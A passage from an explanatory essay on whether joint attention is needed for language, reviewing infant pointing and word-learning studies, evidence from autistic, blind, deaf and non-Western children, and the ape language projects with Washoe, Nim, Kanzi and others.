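Liebal and colleagues suspected that two games and two people were too much for the younger infants to remember, so in a second study the infants did just one activity, tidying up, with one adult. Then either she or another familiar adult pointed to a new object. Of 30 infants aged 14 months, 11 put it in the basket when their tidying partner pointed and 5 when the other adult did. At 18 months, 14 of 30 did so for their partner and 8 for the other adult. The whole difference at each age comes from six infants who tidied only for their partner, while none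 tidied only for the other adult. Most of the 14-month-olds did not tidy for either. The study is good evidence that some 14-month-olds can use shared experience to interpret pointing, but weak evidence that infants of that age generally do.

The infants might also have associated each adult with an activity, so that the adult's pointing reminded them of it. Liebal and colleagues respond by citing another experiment from their laboratory, in which an adult held out her hand towards three objects and asked 14-month-olds for "it". The infants gave her the object they had shared with her in a special way, but not if they had only watched her examine it by herself, although watching should have created an association too. So infants distinguish what they did with someone from what they saw her do. Still, they could do this by remembering what they did with her, without thinking about what she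 knows they know.

The ability also seems to grow during the second year. In Liebal, Carpenter and Tomasello's *Infants' Use of Shared Experience in Declarative Pointing*, 18-month-olds chose what to point out to an adult based on what they had enjoyed with her earlier, while results for 14-month-olds were mixed.

### Learning a word from what the speaker looks at

Pointing experiments are evidence about communication before language. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Dare Baldwin designed the best-known experiments on whether children use the same abilities to learn words. A toddler who hears a new word while looking at a new toy in her hands might simply attach the word to that toy. Baldwin gave the child one new toy and kept another in a container in front of the adult. The adult waited until the child was looking at her own toy, then looked into the container and said a made-up word.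 Children of 18 and 19 months looked up to check where the adult was looking, and when somebody later asked them for the toy by that name, they chose the one from the container. Children a couple of months younger did not reliably learn the word for either toy, but they did not mistakenly attach it to their own.

In a later experiment, Baldwin and her colleagues removed the competing toy. According to *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models*, children of 18 to 20 months heard a new word either from a speaker they could see attending to the toy or from a speaker out of sight. They formed a stable link between the word and the toy only when the speaker was visible. This result is more surprising because the word and the toy occurred together in both cases.

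Because the researcher decides where the speaker looks, any difference in children's choices comes from the speaker's gaze and not from some general difference between sociable and unsociable families. These studies establish that 18-month-olds use what a speaker attends to when they learn words, and that they distrust a word when nobody seems to be applying it to anything. But the studies do not establish that children need this cue. In a laboratory a child hears a new word a few times within a few minutes, whereas at home she may hear it hundreds of times. Experiments that Taniguchi and colleagues mention have shown that infants can also learn words by noticing which objects keep appearing when they hear them. By 18 months a child already knows some words, so she may have learned from those that watching the speaker helps.

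Baldwin's task also requires less than joint attention. The child has to know what the adult is looking at, but she need not think that the adult is aware she knows this, or that they are attending to anything together.

### Joint attention and later vocabulary

Tomasello and Farrar's *Joint attention and early language* (1986) observed 24 children playing with their mothers at 15 and 21 months. Mother and child talked more, and had longer conversations, when they were playing with something together. Children whose mothers often named things the child was already attending to during this joint play had larger vocabularies at 21 months, while those whose mothers often tried to redirect their attention had smaller ones. What mothers said outside joint play was unrelated to vocabulary. The researchers then taught new words to ten 17-month-olds, who learned more when the adult named something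 they were already interested in.

The small teaching experiment partly supports the observations, because the adult decided when to follow the child and when to redirect her. However, the result has a simpler explanation than Tomasello's. If children learn words more readily when they hear them while absorbed in the object, following the child's interest helps only because the adult says the word at the right time.

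Carpenter, Nagell and Tomasello (1998) visited 24 infants every month from 9 to 15 months. Most of the infants first shared attention with an adult, then learned to follow an adult's attention, and then to direct it. Infants were ahead in their earliest gestures and words if they spent more time in joint engagement with their mothers and their mothers talked more about what they were attending to. Brooks and Meltzoff (2008), in *Infant gaze following and pointing predict accelerated vocabulary growth*, tested infants at 10 or 11 months. Those who followed an adult's gaze to an object and looked at it for longer gained words faster up to the age of two, even after the researchers controlled for the mothers' education.

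Studies that correlate joint attention with word learning compare children who all have some joint attention, so even a perfect correlation would not show that joint attention is necessary. Among children who drink milk, those who drink more might grow faster, even though children can grow without it. The correlation also does not settle what causes what. Parents may talk more to an infant who responds eagerly, and an infant who learns words quickly may be more rewarding to play with. Tomasello and colleagues accept that studying ordinary development cannot separate an infant's understanding of intentions from her wish to share them, because both appear at around one year of age.

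The correlations are also less dependable than these classic studies suggest. *Developmental Relationships Between Early Vocabulary Acquisition, Joint Attention and Parental Supportive Behaviors* cites a recent review by Astor and Gredebäck in which most studies of joint attention and language found no relation. One likely reason is that researchers define joint attention differently. Some count only where parent and child are looking. Others run a test session and record how the child responds when an adult points or looks at something and, separately, whether she draws the adult's attention to things herself. Armao (2022), in *Joint Attention and Language Development*, assembled 283 results from 44 articles, with 1,370 participants, for a meta-analysis to compare these definitions.

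Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Joint Attention*, applied two definitions of joint attention to the same recordings of 39 British mothers playing with their 12-month-olds. The first counts any half-second or more in which mother and child look at the same object, which suits theories that children learn a word simply by hearing it while looking at the object. The second suits Tomasello's theory. It requires that one partner tries to share attention to an object, the other responds, and the first then acknowledges the response, and it counts touch, gesture and speech as well as looking. The two definitions picked out very different moments. Mothers named an object 634 times, but only 116 of these namings fell within joint attention under both definitions. Episodes lasted 3 seconds on average under the first definition and 29 seconds under the second.

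Both definitions helped predict how many words the children said at 15 months, even after accounting for how many they had said at 12 months and how often their mothers named things. The coordinated definition fitted the data much better, but its advantage shrank when Sander and colleagues tested their statistical models on children left out of the fitting. The coordinated model then explained 62 per cent of the variation on average, against 57 per cent for the other model, and each test group contained only about four children. The result favours Tomasello's side of the dispute, but a long exchange in which both partners respond to each other may also reflect a talkative mother or an easy child. A visible acknowledgement also does not prove that both know they are attending together.

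Another finding favours the simpler theories. Armao reports that Yu and colleagues (2018) found that naming an object predicted vocabulary better when it coincided with the infant's sustained attention to the object than when it coincided with joint attention. A parent's interest may help mainly by keeping the infant looking at the object.

Training studies come closer to showing cause. *Quantifying latent social motivation and its associations with joint attention and language* notes that some programmes that teach joint attention to young autistic children have improved their language, and that the improvement depended on gains in joint attention. If that holds, joint attention helps these children learn language. It would not show that joint attention is necessary, which has to be tested in children who have little of it.

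### Autistic children and children with Williams syndrome

Autistic children point to request things but seldom to share an interest, and they tend to develop joint attention late. Many still learn to speak, some very well. Akhtar and Gernsbacher (2007), in *Joint Attention and Vocabulary Development*, conclude that joint attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning words. They argue that word learning can occur without it in autism, Williams syndrome and typical development, and that children with Down syndrome can have joint attention without comparable vocabulary growth.

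Children with Williams syndrome have a serious weakness in joint attention. Moll and colleagues cite them in support of Tomasello because they learn language late, while Akhtar and Gernsbacher cite them against him because they do learn words. Together, these findings are evidence that joint attention helps children learn language but that a serious weakness in it does not stop them from learning.

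The evidence on autism is more contested. *Is diminished Joint Attention really not a problem for word learning in autism?*, a post on a website about facilitated communication, objects that some of the studies that Akhtar and Gernsbacher cite measured the wrong thing. One of them recorded whether a child looked up at the researcher's eyes when she covered the child's hands or withdrew a toy. This shows whether the child checks on an adult, but not whether the child can follow the adult's gaze to an object, which Baldwin's task requires. The distinction matters because a child who never starts joint attention may still respond to it, and a meta-analysis has found that language may be more strongly related to responding than to starting.

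According to Armao, a further meta-analysis found that joint attention predicts language more strongly in autistic children than in typically developing ones. This could be because a modest amount of joint attention is enough for learning language, and most typically developing children have that amount while some autistic children fall short of it. The result would be odd if autistic children learned language by a quite different route.

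Some autistic children seem to learn language differently. Mikhail Kissine and his colleagues have described a few autistic children in Tunisia who speak Modern Standard Arabic in everyday life. Tunisian families speak Tunisian Arabic at home, and young children hear the standard language mostly from cartoons. Cartoon characters can't see what a child is looking at or adjust to her. These cases are evidence that a child can learn a great deal of a language from people with whom she shares no attention. They don't prove that a child could learn a first word from a screen alone, because these children also had families who talked to them.

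### Overhearing, and places where adults seldom teach infants

Typically developing children also learn words that nobody addressed to them. In experiments by Nameera Akhtar and her colleagues (2001), one adult used a new word for an object while talking to another adult, with a two-year-old sitting nearby. The children learned the word about as well as children who were addressed directly. Floor and Akhtar (2006) found that 18-month-olds could also learn words by listening in.

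The child who overhears can do everything Baldwin's task requires, because she can see what the speakers are attending to. Tomasello can also say that she is observing a joint attentional scene and can imagine herself in it. But neither adult is attending to the object with her, and they may not know that she is listening. If "joint" means that both parties know they are attending together, then a child who learns a word by overhearing does so without joint attention between teacher and learner. This doesn't show that a child could learn this way from the start, since an 18-month-old has already had months of joint attention and knows some words.

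Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) made day-long recordings of ten children under three in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, where adults rarely talk to infants. People spoke to them for less than four minutes an hour on average, yet the children began to babble, say words and combine them at roughly the ages known from Western studies. This is strong evidence against the idea that children need constant teaching. But the children did have some conversation, and it came in concentrated bursts.

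Shneidman and Goldin-Meadow (2012) studied another Mayan community, in Yucatán, where one-year-olds also hear mostly speech between other people. The number of different words that adults addressed to a child at 24 months predicted her later vocabulary, but the number she overheard did not. This finding is in tension with the overhearing experiments. Perhaps children can learn from overheard speech when an experimenter makes the object obvious, but benefit less from ordinary adult talk about absent people and past events.

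Joint attention also occurs outside face-to-face teaching. Liszkowski and colleagues (2012) placed infants and caregivers from seven very different cultures in the same setting, a room with interesting things to look at. By 10 to 14 months, infants in all seven cultures pointed at similar rates. Differences in how much adults talk to infants therefore don't show that any society lacks joint attention.

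### Whether joint attention has to be visual

Blind children cannot follow a gaze or see a pointing finger. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024), in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, compared parents' reports of the words said by 40 congenitally blind children and several thousand sighted ones. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, though this varied greatly, and the kinds of words they said were much the same. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman had earlier studied a blind girl for whom the word "look" had to do with exploring things by touch. When they asked her to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands.

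Tomasello's defenders can reply that joint attention does not require sight. A mother and her blind son can both hold a toy and feel each other's hands on it. She can follow his interest by listening to what he bangs, and he can check hers by her voice. In *On Privileging the Role of Gaze in Infant Social Cognition*, Akhtar and Gernsbacher (2008) argue that theories of early development rely too much on gaze and neglect other cues. This weakens some of their own counterexamples, because if the usual measures record only looking, a child who scores low on them may still share attention in other ways.

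Deaf children are a useful comparison because they rely on vision more than hearing children do. A child learning a sign language cannot watch her mother's hands and look at an object at the same time. *Caregivers Use Joint Attention to Support Sign Language Acquisition in Deaf Children* reports on 36 deaf children learning American Sign Language. Those whose attempts at joint attention with their caregivers succeeded more often and lasted longer had larger vocabularies. Vocabulary was not related to how often the child started these attempts. How two people share attention can evidently depend on the senses they have, but sharing attention is still linked to vocabulary.

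The reply risks making the theory untestable. If researchers infer from a blind child's words that he must have shared attention, then no child who learns words can count against the theory. To avoid this, they have to say beforehand what joint attention would look like through touch and sound, much as Liszkowski and colleagues did for pointing. A blind one-year-old might put a toy into his mother's hand, wait for her to say something about it, and push it at her again if she talks about something else. Researchers could count such exchanges before he speaks, without knowing how many words he later learns. The theory would predict that blind children who have more of these exchanges learn words sooner, even when their parents talk equally often. A child who had none but learned words on time would be evidence against it.

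Broadening joint attention to include other senses does not help explain word learning from cartoons or overheard conversations, because in those cases one party does not know about the other. Counting them as joint attention would drop the requirement that both parties know they are attending together, which distinguishes joint attention from two people looking at the same crane. A more defensible position is that joint attention is necessary for a child's first words, after which she can learn others in many ways. A clear counterexample would be a child who learned to talk without ever sharing attention with anyone through any sense. None of the groups of children described here is such a case, and no researcher could ethically create one.

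## What the ape language projects recorded

Starting in the 1960s, several psychologists taught apes to use symbols. Tomasello holds that apes lack joint attention altogether. If he is right, an ape could learn symbols as a way of getting things but would hardly ever use them just to tell somebody something. The psychologists recorded many thousands of signs and key presses, but they have never agreed about what the apes understood.

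### Signs, plastic chips and keyboards

In the 1940s, psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home and gave her speaking lessons. According to Science News' *A ‘talking’ ape’s death signals the end of an era* (2025), she could say "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up" after seven years. Chimpanzees' vocal anatomy seemed to be the obstacle, so later researchers gave them words they could produce with their hands.

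Allen and Beatrix Gardner used American Sign Language with Washoe, a young chimpanzee, and taught her signs by shaping her hands. By age four she used more than 100 signs, sometimes several in a row. The psychologist Roger Brown compared the news to a seismometer on the moon starting to tap out an SOS.

David Premack taught a chimpanzee called Sarah to use plastic chips of different colours and shapes as words. The chip for "apple" was blue, but when asked what colour an apple was, she chose the chip for "red". Schoenemann (2022), in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, takes this as evidence that she understood what the chip stood for.

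Duane Rumbaugh's team gave another chimpanzee, Lana, a keyboard of lexigrams, which are abstract shapes that each stand for a word. She learned to press sequences such as "please machine give M&M". Two other psychologists analysed about 14,000 of her sequences and concluded that she needed to know only two things to produce nearly all of them, the lexigram for each reward and which of six stock sequences to put it in. If the food was already in the machine, the sequence began "please machine give", and if not, it began "please put into machine". Rumbaugh replied that her later sequences were too varied for this explanation.

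The psychologist Herbert Terrace was not persuaded, because only 512 of the 881 later sequences were well formed. His *In the Beginning Was the "Name"* (1985) compares Lana's sequences to the digits people enter at a cash machine, which nobody would take for a sentence meaning "please machine give cash".

### Nim's apparent grammar

Terrace had by then run his own project with a male chimpanzee called Nim to find out whether an ape could form sentences. The Gardners' records could not settle this question. The Gardners had rarely noted the order of Washoe's signs, so they counted "more tickle" and "tickle more" as the same combination.

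Nim came to a family in New York at two weeks old. He later lived with resident trainers and had lessons in a classroom at Columbia University. His teachers signed to him and to one another, and whispered his signs into a tape recorder. They counted a sign as learned once three people had independently seen him use it without help and he had used it five days in a row. When he was nearly four, he knew 125 signs.

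Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, analysed 19,203 combinations of two or more signs that Nim made between the ages of 18 and 35 months. There were 5,235 different types, counting "banana eat" and "eat banana" separately. Nim's two-sign combinations seemed to follow rules of order. He put "more" first 974 times and second 124 times, and "give" first 271 times and second 77 times. When he combined a verb such as "tickle" with "me" or "Nim", he put the verb first 788 times and second 158 times.

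Terrace's team considered two simpler explanations. One was that Nim had memorised his combinations one by one, but there were more than 2,700 types with two or three signs alone. The other was that he had separate habits for each position, such as starting with "more" and ending with "me", without relating one sign to the other. If so, it should be possible to predict how often he made a combination by multiplying two frequencies:

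P("me eat") = P("me" comes first) × P("eat" comes second)

The team compared 124 such predictions with what Nim had signed and found a correlation of 0.0036, which is practically zero. So habits of this kind did not explain the order of Nim's signs, which seemed to follow a grammatical rule. Terrace recalls in *Project Nim*, his reply to a 2011 documentary of the same name, that he believed he had the strongest evidence so far that a chimpanzee could use such a rule.

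Nim's longer utterances were less impressive. A child who says "sit chair" may later say "sit daddy chair", which adds information. Nim's most frequent two-sign combination was "play me", and his most frequent three-sign combination was "play me Nim", which adds none. He also often repeated signs. His most frequent four-sign combination was "eat drink eat drink", and his longest utterance, 16 signs, used only "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you". Over 19 months, the mean length of his utterances stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs, although his vocabulary grew from 42 signs to 125. Hearing and deaf children start from a similar mean length, but theirs increases.

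The team also tried to sort 1,262 of the two-sign combinations by meaning, as researchers do with young children. Most fitted one of 20 categories, such as an object and the one who benefits from it. But Nim was the one who benefited in 99 per cent of the combinations in that example category, so we can't tell from the record whether he was following a rule about who benefits or was merely in the habit of signing "me" after the name of a food.

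### What was on the videotapes

About a year after Nim returned to his birthplace in Oklahoma, Terrace was watching a tape he had seen at least a dozen times when he noticed that Nim's teachers made the same signs as Nim about a quarter of a second before he did. Until then he had watched Nim's hands, because he thought they were making history. He had also published photographs of Nim signing "me hug cat", in which the teacher signed "you" while Nim signed "me", and "who?" while Nim signed "cat".

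His team then transcribed three and a half hours of tape from nine sessions recorded when Nim was between 26 and 44 months old. They compared the transcripts with a study in which the psychologist Lois Bloom and her colleagues observed children talking with adults. The children's figures below are from when they were about 21 months old and their utterances were about as long as Nim's.

| What the learner does | Nim | Children |
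|---|---|---|
| Speaks or signs after an adult without a clear pause | 87% | 69% |
| Repeats all or part of what the adult said and adds nothing | 39% | 18% |
| Repeats some of it and adds something | 7% | 21% |
| Signs or speaks at the same time as the adult | 71% | Almost never |

The first row is the least informative, because a child who answers questions also speaks straight after an adult. Nim's share varied between 59 and 91 per cent, and the children's between 53 and 78. The figure for signing at the same time as the teacher is striking, and in most of these cases Nim began while the teacher was still signing. But Terrace and colleagues could compare it only with a few researchers' reports that the children on their tapes hardly ever interrupted.

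Imitation is better evidence. Of Nim's utterances that followed a teacher's, 39 per cent were imitations. That is about a third of all his utterances, compared with 18 per cent of the children's. The children's share fell to 2 per cent as their sentences got longer, but Nim never stopped imitating. When he added to a teacher's signs, he usually added an all-purpose sign such as "me", "you", "hug" or "eat".

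These findings undermined the evidence for grammar because Nim's teachers often signed in English word order. If Nim was copying part of what they signed, his word order came from them. Terrace's team could not check whether he had done so in the 19,000 combinations, because they had only the teachers' spoken reports of most of them. The tapes don't prove that Nim copied his word order, but they remove the main reason to think he didn't.

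Films of other apes showed the same pattern. In one that the Gardners made, Washoe signs 35 combinations, each after a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. She signed her best-known combination, "baby in my drink", when there was a doll in her cup, but her teacher had drilled her on similar scenes and then pointed at the doll and the cup in turn. Washoe also signed "water bird" when her trainer, Roger Fouts, asked her what a swan was. She may have invented a name for swans, or named the water and then the bird. Deciding between these would require knowing whether she regularly put a describing sign before the sign for a thing.

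### Nim's upbringing

The Gardners and Francine Patterson, who taught signs to the gorilla Koko, criticised Terrace's methods. Beatrix Gardner titled her review of the project "Who taught whom?" Much in Nim's history supports such criticism. Besides his resident carers, 60 volunteers taught him over less than four years, and not all of his teachers signed fluently. Nim became more and more upset when his teachers changed, and new ones found it increasingly hard to hold his attention. Terrace's team reported all this in their 1979 paper and advised future researchers to use a small, stable group of teachers.

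Drilling may also have caused some of the imitation. If a teacher holds up a banana and keeps asking for a sign, a chimpanzee that is unsure which sign she wants does best to copy hers. Savage-Rumbaugh, McDonald and colleagues (1986), in *Spontaneous Symbol Acquisition and Communicative Use By Pygmy Chimpanzees (Pan paniscus)*, suspect that drilling is why Nim made so many combinations. They counted 2,540 non-imitative combinations by the ape they studied over a similar period, and think that most of Nim's 19,000 were redundant answers to repeated questions.

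Terrace could point out that Nim signed the same way at home as in the classroom, and that the films of Washoe showed the same pattern although the Gardners had raised her. But those films were edited, and many scenes were drills or vocabulary tests. Terrace assumed they showed the apes at their best. In 1985 he added that, with one partial exception, nobody had published unedited tapes of an ape making spontaneous, uncopied combinations. The exception was Lyn Miles, who had judged 37 per cent of the orangutan Chantek's utterances to be spontaneous but had not yet looked for grammar in them.

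The Nim project is strong evidence that teachers' notes are unreliable without film, but weaker evidence of what a chimpanzee could learn under better conditions.

### Kanzi, who learned without drills

Kanzi was a bonobo, a species called the pygmy chimpanzee in older papers. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying to teach his adoptive mother, Matata, to use lexigrams, which are symbols on a keyboard, but Matata made little progress. Kanzi, then an infant, was present at the lessons and often disrupted them. When he was two and a half, Matata left for a few months to breed, and Kanzi immediately began searching the keyboard for particular symbols. If he asked for an apple and somebody brought him an apple, a banana and an orange, he ate the apple.

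Savage-Rumbaugh's team therefore gave Kanzi no lessons. People talked to him and pointed to lexigrams as they spoke, and his food did not depend on learning symbols. The team was also stricter than Terrace about what counted as knowing a word. Kanzi had to use a symbol spontaneously and correctly on nine out of ten occasions, and then do something that matched it on nine out of ten more. For example, a request to go to the treehouse counted only if he then led the way there.

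At first Kanzi tied some words to a routine. He learned "strawberries" while eating mushrooms on a forest path, just before people took him to a strawberry patch. For some days he used the word only on that path, to ask to go to the patch. Later he used it to ask for the berries themselves, and he ran to grab them when somebody talked of hiding them. For about two months, his half-sister Mulika pressed the symbol for "milk" whatever she wanted, and pointed to show what she meant. She seems to have understood that pressing a symbol was a way to address people before she learned what the symbols meant.

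Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues compared how much of each learner's output was imitated and how much was spontaneous, meaning that nobody had elicited it by prompting him, questioning him or showing him something.

| Learner | Imitated | Spontaneous |
|---|---|---|
| Kanzi | 11% | 80% |
| Mulika | 20% | 67% |
| Nim | 39% | 56% |
| A child at the first stage of combining words | 18% | 82% |

Although 87 per cent of Nim's utterances followed a teacher's, more than half count as spontaneous here, because a reply can contain new signs. The figures for Kanzi include single words, which made up the great majority of his utterances. They come from computer records and notes made on the spot, the kind of evidence that had misled Terrace, but the team checked the notes against four and a half hours of tape. Two observers both scored 37 utterances. They agreed on which symbols Kanzi had used in all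 of them and disagreed only once about whether an utterance was spontaneous. The check was small, but it suggests the notes are unlikely to have left out prompts on the scale of Nim's.

Only 6 per cent of Kanzi's utterances were combinations, but these usually added information. He liked to watch people chase each other, so he pressed "chase", took one person's hand and pushed it towards another, which showed who was to chase whom. None of Nim's combinations named anyone other than himself as the beneficiary. Kanzi's combinations were still requests, however.

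### Mere imitators, or unable to imitate

Terrace's team counted Nim's imitation as evidence against his language ability. In 1987 Tomasello and his colleagues, after studying young chimpanzees learning to use a tool, concluded that apes lack the human ability to imitate. Gillespie-Lynch, Greenfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *The role of dialogue in the ontogeny and phylogeny of early symbol combinations* that researchers had dismissed apes both for imitating and for being unable to imitate. They add that children may learn to combine words partly by imitation, so Nim's imitation was very human behavior.

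Researchers followed a boy and two apes to find out how much learners depend on what they have heard or seen. The apes, a bonobo named Panbanisha and a chimpanzee named Panpanzee, grew up together with lexigrams. The researchers listed every new combination that included an action word and searched earlier conversations for a precedent, which could be a phrase someone else had used or one the learner and a partner had put together. For example, the boy reached for a lid and said "lid", and his mother said that he wanted to put the lid on. A month later he said "lid on".

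The researchers found no precedent for 202 of Panbanisha's 375 combinations, 118 of Panpanzee's 263 and 170 of the child's 246. In all three, the share without a precedent grew with age. The child looks most independent, but observers recorded him only about once a month and the apes for eight hours a day, so they were more likely to miss his precedents. However, they also discarded many more of the apes' combinations as errors or as unclear in meaning. With one learner from each species, the study can't establish how species differ.

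Imitation is a poor objection in itself, but Terrace's complaint was that Nim never got beyond it, and the progress of two other apes does not answer that. Terrace and Tomasello were also concerned with different abilities. Nim repeated signs that his teacher was making at that moment, whereas Tomasello was interested in whether an animal learns a new way of doing something by copying how others do it. Upbringing affects even this ability. In 1993 Tomasello, Savage-Rumbaugh and a colleague found that apes raised with lexigrams were better than toddlers at copying an action after a delay.

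### Six hundred and sixty requests

Kanzi seemed to understand more than he could express, including spoken English. To test this, Savage-Rumbaugh's team gave him and a two-year-old girl, Alia, the same 660 spoken requests, many of them odd, such as to put pine needles in the refrigerator. Linguistic Discovery's *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?* reports that Kanzi carried out 74 per cent correctly and Alia 65 per cent. Kanzi was about eight at the time, so the comparison does not show that he learned faster. For 416 of the requests to Kanzi, the speaker stood behind a one-way mirror so that she could not give him hints with her eyes or hands.

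A listener who knows only the words "pine needles" and "refrigerator" can guess what to do with them. Word order matters more in pairs such as "pour the Coke in the lemonade" and "pour the lemonade in the Coke". Kanzi heard 20 such pairs, and the team scored 31 of his 40 responses as correct, 7 as partly correct and 2 as the reverse of the request. The psychologist Clive Wynne called this scoring unreasonably generous. When asked to pour the juice in the egg, for example, Kanzi sniffed and shook the bowl with the egg in it. He poured the juice only after the experimenter repeated and reworded the request, and the team scored him as correct.

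Schoenemann compared the results with random responses and found that Kanzi did far better than chance. By the original scoring, he got both sentences right in 12 of the 20 pairs. An ape who knew the nouns but guessed at the order would get about five. In four pairs, the speaker was in view for at least one request or other people in the room could hear it. Without those pairs, he got both right in 8 of 16, where guessing would give four. That margin is smaller, and doubts about the scoring reduce it further. But an ape who ignored word order should often have done the reverse of what he was told, and the team recorded this only twice. Schoenemann concludes that Kanzi understood one device of English grammar, using word order to show who does what to what, but does not claim that he understood grammar as a whole.

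Kanzi's record is better evidence of understanding than anything in Nim's. It does not show that Kanzi used words for anything beyond requests, since all 660 sentences were either instructions to him or statements about what somebody was about to do.

### From no grammar to no words

In 1979 Terrace's team still accepted that apes can learn many separate symbols, but suspected that apes used them mainly to get rewards and not to identify things. By 1985 Terrace thought this difference mattered more than grammar. For him, a child who says "cow" while putting a toy cow on a table is using a name, because she wants only to let her mother know that she has noticed it. He argued that if people used words only to ask for things, they would have little reason to arrange them in sentences, because pointing and looking would usually be enough.

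He took part of this argument from Savage-Rumbaugh's own work with two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin. They could use a lexigram to ask for a food but still fail to name the same food when asked what it was, and they needed special training to do both. Animals may also exchange symbols successfully without naming anything. In an experiment by B. F. Skinner and two colleagues, one pigeon pecked the word for a colour that only it could see, and a second pigeon then pecked that colour. Both got food, and nothing suggests that either was trying to tell the other anything.

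Sherman and Austin went further than the pigeons. In one experiment, one chimpanzee needed a tool to reach some food, and the other had the tools in the next room. They got the right tool 92 per cent of the time using lexigrams, but only 10 per cent with the keyboards switched off, although they could still see and hear each other. If the one with the tools was not paying attention, the other repeated his request or pointed to it. In a later experiment, each chimpanzee looked at five objects, walked to another room, pressed the lexigram for the one he was going to choose, and came back to hand it over. Sherman was right on 50 of 53 trials and Austin on 46, and they could not eat what they chose. Terrace called this the first well-documented case of a chimpanzee directing someone's attention to an object without getting an immediate concrete reward, but he noted that both seemed to expect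 food, tickling or praise.

In 1985 Terrace still thought that Kanzi might surpass the other apes, but by 2019 he held that chimpanzees can't learn words at all. Writing on the website Rorotoko about his book *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language and Only Humans Can*, he says the best explanation of why they can't learn language is that they lack intersubjectivity and joint attention. He uses "intersubjectivity" to mean the gazes and emotions that parents and babies share in the first months. His explanation is close to Tomasello's, though the two disagree about these early exchanges.

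Terrace's explanation does not come from his data, because his team measured word order, imitation, interruption and utterance length, but not whether Nim shared attention with anyone. The explanation also gives his critics an argument, since if a learner needs close and lasting relationships in which to share attention, 60 changing volunteers and a classroom were a poor way to find out whether a chimpanzee could learn words. His emphasis on shared gazes is hard to reconcile with his own 1985 article, which reports that Kaluli mothers and babies in New Guinea do not look into each other's eyes. Kaluli children nevertheless learn to speak and to share attention. In his reply to the film, Terrace says that apes lack any ability to perceive what others are thinking, which is close to the 1999 theory that Tomasello abandoned after experiments with chimpanzees.

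### Did the apes ever just tell people things?

Krause and Beran (2020) reply to Terrace's book in *Words matter*, arguing that the published studies contain evidence that chimpanzees and bonobos understood words, and examples of declarative communication and intersubjectivity. They reject what they call the absolutist position that these apes can't learn language or grasp what a word is. A talk at the University of Zurich (2022) made a related criticism, that sceptics such as Terrace set the standard for knowing a sign's meaning too high and lack the data to support their conclusion.

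Terrace is right that the examples are often ambiguous. Austin once pressed "scare", a word he knew from a game with masks, and gestured towards the window as attendants carried an anaesthetised chimpanzee past. He may have been telling his teacher what he had seen. Terrace thinks Austin wanted comfort, though he accepts that this use of the word was new. Kanzi once asked for an apple, took a few bites and dropped it to play. He then pressed "apple" again, picked it up, pressed "apple chase" and ran off with it, looking back at the experimenter. He already had the apple, but he may have been inviting her to chase him for it.

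In 2011 Heidi Lyn and her colleagues compared how two bonobos, a chimpanzee and two children used declaratives. These made up a smaller share of the apes' output than of the children's, but the apes did name things, comment on other individuals and refer to past and future events. The anthropologist Simon Townsend has the same impression of Kanzi, who seemed to use symbols mostly to get things, whereas people often speak just to inform one another. Jensvold, Dombrausky and Collins (2023) report in *Sign Language Studies with Chimpanzees in Sanctuary* that two adult chimpanzees, Tatu and Loulis, kept using most of their signs over eight years, and for a variety of purposes.

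If the records are accurate, apes and children differ here only in degree. Tomasello can reply that people raised these apes and answered nearly everything they pressed or signed, which might have taught them that comments bring a pleasant response. Controlled experiments, in which researchers vary what an ape gains by communicating, are better for separating the two explanations.

### The tests that the dispute produced

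Researchers did not agree on what the projects showed, but the projects produced better ways of examining a learner's words. Each test below addresses a specific mistake that researchers had made or suspected others of making.

| Test | What to check | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneity | Whether anyone modelled, prompted or asked for the words just before | Taking a copied sign for the learner's own |
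| Novelty | Whether the learner uses a word outside the routine in which she learned it, or in combinations that nobody has used with her | Taking a memorised sequence for a sentence |
| Turn-taking | Whether the learner waits, responds to what her partner said and adds to it | Taking signs made until a reward arrives for conversation |
| Declarative use | Whether the learner informs or shows when she gains nothing else by it | Taking a learned way of getting things for a name |
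| Comprehension | Whether the learner acts correctly on other people's words without help from gaze, gesture or routine | Taking correct production for knowledge of meaning |

Comprehension has to be tested separately because an ape may understand more or less than its production suggests. For 63 per cent of his words, Kanzi met the standard for understanding before the standard for use. When tested, Mulika understood a number of symbols she had never used. Sherman and Austin, by contrast, used lexigrams well but picked photographs at random when they heard the spoken word. Researchers who looked only at production would have underestimated Mulika and perhaps overestimated Sherman and Austin.

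The tests are fair to apes only if young children have to take them too. Terrace's team admitted that a child's first word combinations, taken alone, would give little reason to credit her with grammar. They credited children with grammar because their utterances later become longer and more varied, and because they make systematic mistakes that they could not have copied. A test of this kind therefore measures how a learner's language develops as well as what she can do now.

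The declarative test is the hardest to apply, because Terrace wanted researchers to remove rewards as far as possible, and children's comments are rewarded too. A parent looks, smiles and says "yes, a cow!" The 12-month-olds in the pointing experiments also wanted a response. The test therefore has to allow pleasant responses, but it can require that the learner is satisfied only when her partner responds to the thing she pointed out, and not by food or by praise she would have received whatever she said.

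## Controlled experiments on how apes communicate

The language projects did not establish why the apes communicated. In an experiment, researchers can control what an ape knows, what its partner knows and what the ape can gain. They can also test apes that have had no language training and compare them with young children.

### Finding food where a person points

In the object-choice task, an experimenter hides food in one of two containers without letting the ape see which. She then points to the right container, and the ape chooses one. She varies the side from trial to trial, so an ape that ignores her finds the food about half the time. Infants of 14 months do better than this, but apes usually do not.

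Tomasello (2022) suggests in *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* that an ape would need to think something like "he intends that I know where the food is" to solve the task. This thought nests the ape's own knowledge inside another individual's intention. He believes that such nesting does not come naturally to apes, and that this is why they miss the offer of help.

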